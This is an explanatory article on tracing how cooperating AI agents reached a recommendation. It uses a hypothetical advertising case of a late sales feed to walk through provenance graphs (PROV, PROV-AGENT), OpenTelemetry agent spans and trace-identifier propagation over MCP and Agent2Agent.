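# Tracing how AI agents reached a recommendation: reasoning, data sources and records, with advertising as the worked field

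## What it takes to trace a recommendation made by several agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal by planning, calling tools and exchanging messages with other programs. A company can divide one job among several agents, with one gathering and summarising figures and another proposing what to do about them. The person who accepts or rejects the proposal usually sees only the last step. Tracing a recommendation means working back from that step to the data and decisions behind it, and finding out which of them changed the outcome.

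Checking the final answer is no substitute for tracing how the agents reached it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that even a correct answer leaves open which evidence supported it and whether the agent had good grounds for its steps. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) write in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that users want to know why they got a recommendation, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. Tracing deals with the first two questions, and a small case shows why both are harder to answer than they sound.

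### A wrong recommendation without an error

In a hypothetical case, a shoe retailer advertises in online video and in search results. Its measurement agent collects data on costs and sales, which its planning agent uses to propose budgets. The planning agent recommends moving $20,000 of next week's budget from video to search. Its stated reason is that "search is cheaper per sale".

| | Cost over five days | Sales counted | Cost per sale |
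|---|---|---|---|
| Video, as the measurement agent reported it | $60,000 | 1,200 | $50 |
| Search | $64,000 | 2,000 | $32 |
| Video, with all five days of sales | $60,000 | 2,000 | $30 |

The measurement agent gets video sales through a data feed, which is data that an agent receives from outside its own system, such as sales figures, audience lists or prices. The feed was running two days late, so the file held only three days of sales, at 400 a day, and the measurement agent compared them with five days of cost.

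Based on the reported figures, the transfer loses 400 video sales and gains 625 search sales. The recommendation reverses with the complete figures, because the loss rises to about 667 video sales while the gain stays the same.

Yet every step ran as designed. The feed returned a valid file, the measurement agent divided correctly, its message arrived intact, and the planning agent picked the lower of two numbers, so a search of the logs for errors would find none. The planning agent's stated reasoning would not reveal the mistake either. Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text in which a model sets out its steps before or with its answer. Here that text repeats the wrong input, and its conclusion that search is cheaper per sale follows from the figures the agent had. A reviewer who read the explanation and redid the arithmetic would approve the transfer.

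### What a reviewer has to ask

A reviewer works from the trace, which is the stored record of one run, with its instructions, messages, tool calls, results, outputs and times. Provenance is the set of links between an output and the data and steps it came from. A trace of the shoe case could list the sales file, the message and the recommendation as three dated entries without recording how they are connected, so the reviewer would have to guess. Wang and colleagues do not count order in time as a link, since one step can follow another without depending on it.

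With the trace in hand, the retailer's reviewer has six things to settle.

1. What did each agent receive, from whom and in which version? The late sales arrived eventually, so anyone who opens the video data today finds 2,000 sales and cannot reproduce the $50.
2. What did each agent do with it? The measurement agent divided five days of cost by three days of sales.
3. Which input changed the result? The run used four totals, and only the count of video sales was wrong.
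4. Did the evidence justify the claim?
5. Who authorised the action? Someone, or some rule, allows $20,000 to move.
6. Can the reviewer trust the record itself?

### What gets lost between agents

The measurement agent's message left out the crucial fact that the sales covered three days. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measured how statements change in such hand-offs. The study used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia, that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim went through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next, but was given nothing to verify the claim with. In one condition, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other, it received a structured record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence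 and transmission history.

When all five agents used the same model and text alone, 62.67% of the final outputs still meant the same as the original claim. The structured record raised that to 96.95%. The gap was wider in a chain of five different models, with 31.33% for text alone and 95.73% with the structured record.

These effects are large, but the setting was narrow. The models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, the mixed chain ran in a single fixed order, and the experiment used a trained classifier to determine whether two texts had the same meaning. The structured record also required agents to fill in named fields instead of writing free text, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the source information. In the mixed chain, the fourth model returned the full source information in only 64.60% of cases and the fifth in 99.93%.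 Cao and Dou scored each agent against what it received at its own place in the chain, so the fifth model's high score does not establish that the information survived the whole chain.

Faithful transmission also doesn't verify a figure. Their method would have passed "$50 a sale" to the planning agent unchanged. The planning agent needed a note that the sales covered only three of the five days, and it also needed to give the figure less weight because of that note. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests whether models make this kind of adjustment by giving them the same statement under different labels. In one comparison across four models, a statement that competed with a given action lowered that action's score by 2.079 when it was labeled trusted and current, and by 1.098, about half as much, when it was labeled untrusted and stale.

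### Support and influence

An input supports a claim if it justifies that claim, and influences it if the claim would have been different without the input. Research on how language models cite sources was the first to make this distinction. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls support "corroborative attribution" and influence "contributive attribution". Support depends only on the content of the source and the claim, while influence depends on the particular run that produced the claim. A third party can therefore judge support by reading the source and the claim, provided the rules fix in advance how strong the justification has to be, and the verdict would be the same if a different model had written the claim.

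In the shoe case, the measurement agent's message both influenced and supported the statement that search is cheaper per sale, since anyone who takes the message as given must accept the statement. One step earlier, the three-day sales file led to the figure of $50 but did not justify it. A complete sales report in the retailer's accounts would support the correct figure of $30, but it had no influence because neither agent opened it.

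Even a correct average cost per sale only partly supports moving money to search, because the next $20,000 spent there may bring fewer sales than the last.

A reviewer looking for the cause of a mistake needs to know which material influenced the response more than which material supports it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that when a model misreads a fact and writes something false, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, while a search for influence leads to the misread fact. Their method deletes random selections of sentences from the material the model was given and computes, for each deletion, how probable the original response remains. It then fits a simple additive model that gives each sentence a weight. Most weights are at or near zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough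 to score 98 sentences. The scores can be checked directly by removing the highest-ranked sentences, which should make the original response much less probable.

Deletion cannot identify missing data as the cause of an error. In the shoe case, it would correctly rank the measurement agent's message high, but the error came from two days of sales that were missing from the material and so could not be deleted. The reviewer has to know from elsewhere that the material should have included five days of sales.

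### Replay

A reviewer who suspects the sales count can test it by replay, which means running the agents again with one input or step changed to see whether the recommendation changes. Here the reviewer substitutes the complete video file, lets the measurement agent compute $30, and checks whether the planning agent still favours search. If it now favours video and nothing else has changed, the late feed led it to favour search the first time.

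The result depends on which change the reviewer tries. Video and search cost the same per sale when video has 1,875 sales. Restoring one of the missing days brings video's count to 1,600 and its cost per sale to $37.50, so search still looks cheaper. Video looks cheaper only if the reviewer restores both days. A reviewer who restored them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A single replay is also weak evidence because language models can answer the same input differently each time.

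### Recorded, inferred and declared links

The confidence a link in a reconstruction deserves depends largely on how the link came about. A survey by Wang and colleagues sorts links by origin into instrumented (or, more plainly, recorded), inferred and declared.

| Link | How it comes about | Example from the shoe case | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The software writes it down as it runs | The measurement agent's step used the three-day file | That the step received the file |
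| Inferred | A person, a model or a test establishes it afterwards | Replay with the full file reverses the recommendation | As much as the test or judgement behind it |
| Declared | The agent asserts it, as a citation or a stated reason | "Search is cheaper per sale" | That the agent made the assertion |

A recorded link is the most dependable kind, but it shows the least. If a step receives ten documents and depends on only one, the log will still list all ten. Showing influence therefore requires an inferred link in nearly every case. The exception is a step that the software starts in response to an event, such as a retry after an error, because the program's rules establish the cause. Showing support always requires a judgement about content, whoever makes it.

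Declared links are the weakest. An agent can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. The planning agent's stated reason matches the numbers it received. That match alone does not prove that the numbers influenced the agent, but a replay with different numbers could.

Logging more detail will not turn a record of use into proof of influence. For an agent that auditors must later examine, Wang and colleagues recommend ordinary step-level logging rather than logging every fragment of text the model produces, with the rest of the budget going to the ability to replay runs and to written rules for judging support. The same reasoning applies to blame. The log shows only that the measurement agent sent a message, so the claim that it caused the bad recommendation is an inference, and a report that presents it as a logged fact claims too much.

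### Permission and the integrity of the record

The reviewer cannot learn from these links whether the planning agent was allowed to move the money. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine relations between data and steps, and leaves open a possible tenth, from an action to the policy that permitted it. The *Glossary* of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines "action authorization" as a process in which a verifier challenges an agent to prove that it may act on a user's behalf. Such a proof could show that the retailer had allowed transfers of $20,000, but it would be just as valid for the mistaken transfer as for a sound one.

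The record's value to an outsider depends on who could have altered it. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of agent-logging systems and found no mention of signing or other protection against later changes, so whoever operates the agents could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This hardly matters to an engineer debugging her own system, but it matters a good deal if an outside agency runs the retailer's agents and also holds the only log of what they did. A tamper-evident record is built so that a reader can detect later changes.

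Raza and colleagues propose a standard bundle for auditors, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of tools, information on policy and fairness, and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes when the file changes. For the shoe retailer, hashes would make it possible to tell the versions apart, because the hash of the three-day file would not match that of the file in the feed today. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the packet in a deployed system. A hash can be used to detect changes to a file but not errors in its original contents, so a sealed record of this run would still include the $50.

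### When the data belong to other companies

So far both agents have belonged to the retailer, but in advertising the figures often come from someone else. The advertiser is the company that pays for the advertisement, here the retailer. The publisher owns the website, app or channel that shows it. Each showing is an impression, and sellers commonly quote a price per thousand impressions. At $10 per thousand, a million impressions cost $10,000. Advertisers and their agencies buy impressions from many publishers through a demand-side platform. Publishers offer theirs for sale through a supply-side platform.

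Buyer agents are beginning to act for advertisers, and seller agents for publishers or their sales platforms. Prebid, which publishes open-source advertising software, documents a seller agent that translates buyer agents' requests into operations on the publisher's ad server, the system that delivers the advertisements. These operations range from finding what is for sale to reporting what ran.

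In such an arrangement, the $60,000 of video cost might start in a publisher's ad server and pass through a seller agent and a buyer agent before reaching the measurement agent. The retailer's own trace would begin where the figure entered the retailer's system. The earlier steps can be traced only if the other companies recorded them. Some do. For example, Digiday describes a seller agent from the firm Swivel that logs every element of its conversations with buyer agents and every object created in the publisher's ad server. That log is on the seller's side, so the retailer's reviewer would have to ask for it.

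## PROV-AGENT: a graph of what each agent used and produced

Even if the retailer had the seller's log as well as its own, the two logs would not show how an event in one led to an event in the other. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a shared vocabulary for describing such links. PROV-AGENT, a model developed mainly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, extends that vocabulary to agents built on language models.

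### The vocabulary of 2013

PROV uses a graph with three types of node to describe how something came about. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a painting. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term covers the shoe retailer, its staff and its two AI agents.

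Four relations do most of the work:

- *Used* links an activity to an entity: the measurement step used the sales file.
- *Was generated by* links an entity to the activity that produced it: the message was generated by the measurement step.
- *Was derived from* links two entities: the figure of $50 was derived from the sales file.
- *Was attributed to* links an entity to an agent: the recommendation was attributed to the planning agent.

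A chain of use and generation between two entities is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the first entity must also have affected the second. W3C does not specify when derivation holds. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint.

The "fixed aspects" of an entity matter when data change. W3C treats the BBC news home page of 23 March 2012 as a different entity from the BBC news page in general, and calls the dated page a specialization of the general one. Likewise, the three-day sales file and the complete file that later replaced it are two entities, even if both had the same address in the feed. A reviewer can tell which one an agent received only if the software created a new entity for each version.

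PROV can also record that one agent *acted on behalf of* another. In W3C's example, a student acts on behalf of a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the standard does not specify how much responsibility each one bears. A chain from the planning agent to the retailer would show who the agent worked for, but not how much money it was allowed to move.

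### Adding prompts and model calls

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) observe in *PROV-AGENT* that agent frameworks typically record prompts and responses separately from the rest of the workflow. A reviewer can then read what an agent wrote but cannot follow it into later steps. Their model puts the prompts, the responses and the rest of the workflow in one graph.

PROV-AGENT treats an AI agent as a special case of PROV's agent. Each tool run and each call to a language model is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a named model, stored with its provider and settings, and generates a response that is attributed to the agent. If a tool run relied on a model call, the graph links the run to the call with *was informed by*, PROV's term for one activity using something that another generated. The agent's decision is an entity that the next step can use. The graph also includes ordinary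 computing tasks, with details such as which machine ran them and how heavily they loaded it.

To capture all this, Souza and colleagues build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Each MCP tool has defined inputs and return values, so software can record both whenever the tool runs. The developer adds a one-line marker above the tool's code and sends calls to the language model through a wrapper, which stores the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Their open-source system, Flowcept, collects the remaining records from scripts, workflow software, message queues, databases and file systems while the work runs, an approach they call data observability. A central service then merges the records into one database.

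The graph's links come from records, which are only as complete as the instrumentation. If a model call bypasses the wrapper, its prompt and response are not recorded. The first version also stores only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the data model has room for the version of the agent's tools. If the retailer had changed the measurement agent's code between two runs, the agent's entry would look the same for both.

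### The test on a 3D-printing workflow

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for printing metal parts that is under development at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the consequences of several settings for the next layer, and another routine scores them. An agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o, a language model running in the cloud, and chooses a setting. Each decision is an input to the next, so an early error could spread through the whole part.

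They describe five queries over the resulting graph:

1. Starting from a decision, go back to the first data behind it.
2. For layer 2, show the decision, the scores on offer and the reasoning.
3. For a surprising decision, show the exact prompt and response.
4. Starting from a decision, go forward to the later activities it influenced.
5. Starting from a faulty decision, go back to the origin of the error and forward to the results it affected.

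Souza and colleagues call this demonstration a preliminary evaluation. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation did not yet exist, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one across the printer site, the cloud and the supercomputer. They do not report how much time recording added or how much storage it took. They also did not plant errors with known origins and count how many a user could trace, so it remains unclear how well the method finds faults.

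The wording of the queries implies that the graph records more than it does. The "reasoning" in the second query is the text of the model's response, which is a declared link. The fourth query follows use and generation from one decision to the next. In a part with 1,000 layers, each decision uses the one before it, so a query from layer 2 would return all 998 later decisions, even if a different choice at layer 2 would have changed none of them. The third and fifth queries start from a decision that someone has already recognised as surprising or faulty, but nobody at the shoe retailer has noticed such a decision.

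### From the shoe recommendation back to the feed

For the shoe case, suppose that the five days of advertising ran from Monday to Friday and that the agents did their work on Saturday morning. The graph, without the separate nodes for prompts and model calls, looks like this:

```
Recommendation: move $20,000 from video to search
  was generated by → planning step (planning agent)
    used → message: video $50 a sale, search $32 a sale
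      was generated by → measurement step (measurement agent)
        used → video cost: $60,000
        used → search cost: $64,000
        used → search sales: 2,000
        used → video sales file: 1,200 sales
          was generated by → feed export, Saturday 06:00
```

A query traces the recommendation back to the planning step that generated it. That step used one message, which the measurement step generated from four totals, one of them from the feed. The query therefore reaches the faulty file, but nothing marks it as faulty. The export finished on Saturday morning, so the file looks as fresh as the other inputs. W3C defines generation time as the moment when an entity was completely created, so a file created on Saturday can hold sales that stop on Wednesday.

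The reviewer needs to know which days each total covers. The software must have stored "Monday to Wednesday" with the video sales and "Monday to Friday" with the video cost, because the query needs both spans to compare them. PROV has no standard field for the days a total covers. Users can add their own attributes, but W3C does not define what those attributes mean, so the retailer would also have to write a rule for using them, such as one that lets a step divide one total by another only if both cover the same days. A query with that rule stops at the measurement step. It could run before the $20,000 moves, since it does not depend on anyone suspecting an error.

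The software has to store the span at the time of the run. A PROV-AGENT graph can point to data files kept elsewhere, and if the feed has since overwritten the file, the pointer leads to the complete count of 2,000. The software could get the span from the first and last sale dates in the file, which gives the right answer here. But if the feed had filled the two missing days with zeros, the dates would have run to Friday and the rule would have missed the error. Catching it would then have required a statement from the feed's operator about how far the counts were complete.

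### Nine relations in place of two

The shoe graph would look the same if the planning agent had ignored the message and always favoured search, because the planning step would still be recorded as using the message and generating the recommendation. Records of use and generation therefore cannot show influence. They can help rule it out, because an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. This reasoning works only if the record is complete, and it doesn't cover what a language model learned in training, which is not an input to the run.

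PROV lacks a support relation for a different reason. It records how things came about and never compares their contents, so it can't express that one statement justifies another. Wang and colleagues therefore define nine relations in four families, each with its own test.

| Family | Relation | In the shoe case | How a reviewer establishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural dependence | Use | The measurement step received the three-day file | From the log |
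| | Generate | The measurement step produced the message | From the log |
| | Update | The complete file replaced the three-day file | From the log if the store keeps version numbers, otherwise by matching successive items |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | The arrival of the message started the planning step | From the log if a program rule started the step, otherwise by replay |
| | Depend-on | With the complete count, the planning step would have favoured video | By replay with the input changed or removed, or by tracking the flow of data |
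| Content derivation | Derive | The $50 is the cost divided by the sales in the file | By comparing contents, or from the agent's own statement |
| Semantic support | Support | The message, taken as given, justifies "search is cheaper per sale" | By judging both texts against a threshold fixed in advance |
| | Contradict | $50 and $30 cannot both be the cost per sale for the same five days | By comparing both statements |
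| | Invalidate | Once the complete file arrives, nobody may rely on the $50 | By comparing contents, dates and the authority of the sources |

The start of the planning step and the replay result are assumptions made for the example. Use, Generate and Derive keep their PROV meanings. Support and Contradict are new, and the other four relations are stronger than their nearest PROV equivalents. Depend-on, for instance, means that the step used the input, as in PROV's *used*, and would have gone differently without it.

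Because Derive and Support are separate links, the graph can record that the $50 came from the sales file but isn't justified by it. The definition of Contradict also helps the reviewer, because it requires both statements to be about the same time. Sales of 1,200 in three days and 2,000 in five can both be true, so a check for contradictions between the two files would find none. The contradiction appears only when someone presents both results as the cost per sale for the whole period.

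### What the survey can establish

The nine relations are a proposal, and the survey behind them is a curated selection. Wang and colleagues began with fifteen works, including PROV, and followed citations in both directions until no new works met their criteria. They ended with 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and three standards or specifications. They screened and coded the works themselves and resolved disagreements about screening by discussion. No independent coder checked the results, and they report no figure for agreement. Another team could start from the same fifteen works and reach different ratings.

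The preprints cluster in a few areas, including agent logging and controls that operate during a run. Wang and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to conclusions about those areas than to conclusions about citing sources, where most of the work has passed peer review.

Their main finding on testing is that no benchmark in their catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final action and its repair. They group the catalogue's 25 entries into six families and rate each family on seven capabilities. Even though each family gets the rating of its best member, none reaches the top rating for provenance relations or for recovery from errors. They argue that more benchmarks of the current kind would not help, because they lack runs that others can replay, with labels on the links.

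Such labels are hard to produce. To measure how complete a trace is, a tester has to know what it left out, which in practice requires a second system that records everything. Testing which inputs a step depended on takes one replay for every candidate link. Judging the accuracy of a whole graph is harder still, because one run can have several defensible graphs. Annotators may disagree, for example, on whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest three ways around this, one of which scores each link separately and gives more weight to links that more annotators asserted. They do not say which the field should choose, so there is not yet an agreed set of correct labels for scoring a graph like PROV-AGENT's.

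The survey found no mention of tamper-evident records in the descriptions of some systems, including PROV-AGENT, though a system could have protections that its description omits.

### Systems published since

*LEDGER* (2026) relies on other systems to capture records and organizes them for a human reviewer. After a run, it arranges the records around claims, actions and checks, so the reviewer can start from a reported result and move to the evidence for it. At the retailer, the reviewer would start from the sentence "search is cheaper per sale" instead of a list of tool calls.

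*Agent libOS* (2026) specifies the records needed to account for an operation and identifies any that are missing. This would expose an unrecorded model call, but it would not by itself expose the late feed, because the file was recorded and the sales are missing from its contents. The paper defines causal links as structural relations among records and explicitly makes no claim about what influenced the model. It contrasts this with AttriGuard, which replays runs to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted content.

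*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the Provenance-Centric Agentic System (PCAS), that it captures causal relationships as each step executes and so shows what caused an action. A recorded link can show this only where a program rule started the step. For a language model's choices, PCAS's support for rerunning selected steps is more relevant.

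The same paper raises the problem of graph size. Dozens of calls and searches over thousands of documents produce a graph that is slow to query when an agent is waiting for permission to act. One remedy it discusses is to keep full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. In the shoe case, this could miss the source of the error, which entered when an agent read a sales file. Moving $20,000 would qualify as high-risk, but reading a file looks harmless. The retailer would have to keep full records for every step that feeds a risky action, and it may not know in advance which steps those are.

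A graph kept by the retailer still begins when the file arrives. Two works on scientific computing, neither about agents, deal with data that pass between systems. *ProvCards* (2026) notes that the components of a workflow record provenance separately, in different formats and at different levels of detail, which makes the records hard to combine. *TRACEs* (2026) embeds the provenance in every file that a step produces, so the history stays with the data. A sales feed built this way could carry its time span into the retailer's system, provided the company that exports the sales writes the time span into the file.

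## OpenTelemetry: logging a run that crosses several agents

A history embedded in a file travels with it, but agents also work through requests and replies that never become files. Engineers follow these with distributed tracing, in which each program that handles a request records its part under a shared identifier and a database assembles the parts later. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for these records and publishes software that produces them.

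### Spans and the identifier that joins them

A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a database query. It has a name, a start and end time, a status and a set of named fields called attributes. When one operation starts another, the second span stores the first span's identifier as its parent ID, so the spans of a run form a tree.

Between programs, the identifiers have to travel with the request. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the same consortium as PROV, fixes their format. On the web they go in a header, a labelled line sent ahead of the request's content. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* gives this example:

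```
traceparent: 00-5b8efff798038103d269b633813fc60c-eee19b7ec3c1b174-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 identify the whole run, and the following 16 identify the span that made the request. The final 01 means the caller has chosen to record the run.

Suppose the shoe retailer's measurement agent requests the video sales from the company that operates the feed.

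1. The software around the agent puts the run's identifier and the current span's identifier in the header.
2. The feed operator's program opens a span of its own, copies the run's identifier and stores the received span identifier as the parent.
3. If that program then queries a database, it sends on the run's identifier with its own span's identifier.
4. Each program sends its finished spans to a store, which groups them by run and attaches each one to its parent.

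The span tree is complete only if all the spans reach the same store or someone combines the stores afterwards. OpenTelemetry calls the spans that share one identifier a trace. A run that loses its identifier halfway leaves two traces, so "span tree" is the clearer name for what the store displays.

Two more fields can accompany the identifiers. The *tracestate* field carries data for particular tracing products, and programs that cannot interpret it pass it on unchanged. The *baggage* field holds any named values that later programs may need, such as a customer number.

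### Names for what agents do

Searching spans from many programs works only if the programs use the same names for the same operations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies names for operations that involve language models.

| Span | Operation | Example from the shoe case |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` | A coordinated process made up of several agents or other model operations | The whole budget run |
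| `invoke_agent` | One call to an agent | The planning agent's work |
| `chat` | One call to a language model | The call that wrote the recommendation |
| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool | Reading the search report |
| `retrieval` | A search in a store of documents | Looking up the retailer's budget rules |

The top of the tree depends on the framework that runs the agents. CrewAI has a separate concept for a group of agents, so its software should report `invoke_workflow`. Google's ADK treats the coordinator as another agent, so under OpenTelemetry's conventions it should report only `invoke_agent`. A reviewer who searches for workflows would therefore miss runs built with ADK.

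Several attributes can record details missing from the PROV-AGENT graph. An agent's span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, so a change in the measurement agent's code would show if the developer had updated the version number. A model call has separate attributes for the model the program requested and the model that produced the response. Both matter for replay, because a provider can use a particular dated version when the program requests a general model name. The span can also hold the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the seed, a number that makes the same output more likely when it is reused.

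The attribute for data sources is less helpful. OpenTelemetry defines it as the identifier that the agent's system uses for a database, website or document collection. The three-day file and the complete one would therefore share an identifier, and the retailer would have to add a version or hash in a custom attribute to distinguish them.

### Version and status

OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as "Development", so names and structures can change. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article from the database company Greptime, lists additions in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. Version 1.39 added names for MCP, v1.40 added the retrieval span, and v1.41 added the workflow span and separate forms of `invoke_agent` for remote agents and for agents in the same program.

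OpenTelemetry has moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on the old page. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026, with v1.42.0 of the main conventions, and found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. The v1.41 series is therefore the last numbered release to define the agent spans. The current text, which adds a `plan` operation, has no version number to cite.

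The changes can hide data from a reviewer. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry says software built for v1.36 or earlier should keep the old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so that existing dashboards don't break. If the measurement agent used the old names and the planning agent the new ones, a search for the new attribute would return only the planning agent's records, without any error.

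OpenInference and OpenLLMetry are older vocabularies than OpenTelemetry's. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes translating their attributes into OpenTelemetry's as the spans arrive. Someone then has to maintain the translation while OpenTelemetry's conventions keep changing. Greptime calls building on the conventions now "a reasonable bet", and Boyu Wang recommends adopting them while keeping track of the version. Both gain from wider use, since Greptime sells storage for such data and Wang writes for a company that sells a gateway producing it.

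### The shoe retailer's run as a span tree

In this version of the shoe case, the feed operator provides the video sales figures through an MCP server, a program that gives agents access to tools or data. The retailer's own tools read the other figures. Curly brackets mark content that the default settings leave out.

```
invoke_workflow weekly_budget
├── invoke_agent measurement_agent
│   ├── chat                             {instructions, choice of tools}
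│   ├── execute_tool read_video_cost     {$60,000}
│   ├── execute_tool read_search_report  {$64,000, 2,000 sales}
│   ├── tools/call get_video_sales       {1,200 sales}    retailer's side
│   │   └── tools/call get_video_sales                    feed operator's side
│   └── chat                             {video $50 a sale, search $32}
└── invoke_agent planning_agent
    └── chat                             {move $20,000 from video to search}
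```

Without the bracketed content, the reviewer learns which agents ran, which models and tools they called, how long each step took and that none failed. Every figure is missing, including the $20,000. The span for a model call still records how many tokens (word fragments) went in and out. A short sales file might make that count lower than usual, but that would be only a weak clue that days were missing.

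The operator has to choose whether to record the content. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks system instructions, input messages and output messages as "opt-in" and warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. Greptime describes three settings for recording content.

- The default records no content.
- The second puts the text in the span's attributes, where it runs into size limits and anyone with access to the spans can read it.
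- The third keeps the text in separate storage, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and leaves only a reference in the span.

According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. The operator then has to run and secure a second system.

With content recording switched on, the reviewer can read the 1,200 sales and the $50, but the tree still doesn't link the two agents' work. Both agents' spans are children of the workflow's span because the workflow started both agents, and a parent link records only which operation started which. PROV-AGENT's graph would show that the planning step used the measurement agent's message. In the OpenTelemetry trace, the reviewer has to find the same "$50" in one agent's output and the other's input, so the connection is an inferred link. OpenTelemetry lets developers link one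 span to another outside the tree, but they have to write the code that adds the link.

The tree can also store the result of a check. An evaluation event has standard fields for a score, a label and an explanation, and the retailer could use them to record the outcome of its rule about matching days. OpenTelemetry supplies only the fields, as Boyu Wang notes, so the retailer's own software would still have to apply the rule.

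### Identifiers over MCP

The two `get_video_sales` spans come from different companies, and they join only if the identifier is passed from one to the other. Greptime reports that this often failed as MCP spread in 2025, leaving the agent and the MCP server with separate span trees and nothing to connect them. An HTTP header cannot always carry the identifier, because MCP can also run between two programs on one computer through their standard input and output, where there are no headers.

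The Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore carries the identifiers inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. An MCP design document fixes their names as `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. MCP normally requires a prefix on names in this field, but the document exempts these three because software already used them without one. If only some developers had added the prefix, programs would have looked for the identifiers under different names and the tree would have split. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that connects code editors to coding agents, would reserve the same three names.

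A Model Context Protocol changelog lists this rule among the minor changes in the MCP version of 28 July 2026. In announcing the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote that a trace could now follow a tool call from the agent's application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls, and appear as one tree. That depends on the software at every step. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the MCP library for Ruby passes the identifiers through unchanged but does not depend on OpenTelemetry, so developers have to connect the two themselves. For the Python library, the developer Kludex (2026) proposed a change that creates spans on both sides and passes the identifiers between them. The change records nothing until the operator sets up OpenTelemetry, so an operator can follow the MCP specification and still have no spans.

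Two other changes in the July release affect tracing. One removed sessions, which had given every request from a client to a server a common session identifier. A server that has to keep information between calls now issues its own identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project prefers this because the model can read the identifier and reuse it across tools. But tool arguments count as content, which the default settings don't record, so the identifier that connects the calls may be missing from the trace a reviewer reads. The change also applies to advertising protocols built on MCP, and PPC Land (2026) reports that ad-tech companies have to rebuild their agent servers for it.

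The release also deprecated Logging, the feature that lets an MCP server send log messages to the agent's side. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but the Model Context Protocol project advises against using it in new software and recommends OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output instead. With either replacement, the server's log normally stays with whoever runs the server. A retailer that received the feed operator's log messages through MCP would have to arrange another way to get them.

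In late September the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, published *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a criticism of MCP by the software engineer Kapil Duraphe. Duraphe credits the July release with letting a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but objects that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. The release supports the objection about logging. The objection about tracing needs qualifying, because MCP now has a standard way to carry trace identifiers, although it does not require anyone to send them or to record or keep spans. The retailer could therefore prove that its measurement agent had permission to read the video feed and still have no record of what the agent received.

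### Identifiers over Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another, often at a different company. It usually runs over HTTP, so the identifiers can travel in the ordinary `traceparent` header. Both sides must again have software that sends, reads and records them. A2A's designers intended agents to cooperate without revealing their memory, plans or tools to each other, so a buyer agent can receive a valid result without any information about the steps that produced it.

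Long tasks are hard to trace in both protocols because the identifier belongs to one request and the answer may come hours later in reply to another. Under MCP's Tasks extension, for instance, the server can answer a call with a handle, and the client then asks for the result in separate requests. If the client's software starts a new tree for each of these requests, the original call and its result end up in different trees. A reviewer could match them if every span recorded the handle, but that would require custom code on both sides.

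### Another company's agent

If the feed operator's server were an agent, the retailer's tree would show one `invoke_agent` span with an answer and no spans beneath it. The operator may have recorded every step under the same run identifier, but in its own store. The retailer's reviewer can then quote that identifier when asking the operator for its part of the record.

Both companies could instead send their spans to a shared store. This would give a complete tree but expose the operator's prompts, suppliers and prices to a customer. A contract could limit the exchange to a few attributes, such as the model, the time, the source file's hash and the days the file covered. For the late feed, the days covered would have been enough. The retailer would still be relying on the operator's account, because an ordinary span can be edited later.

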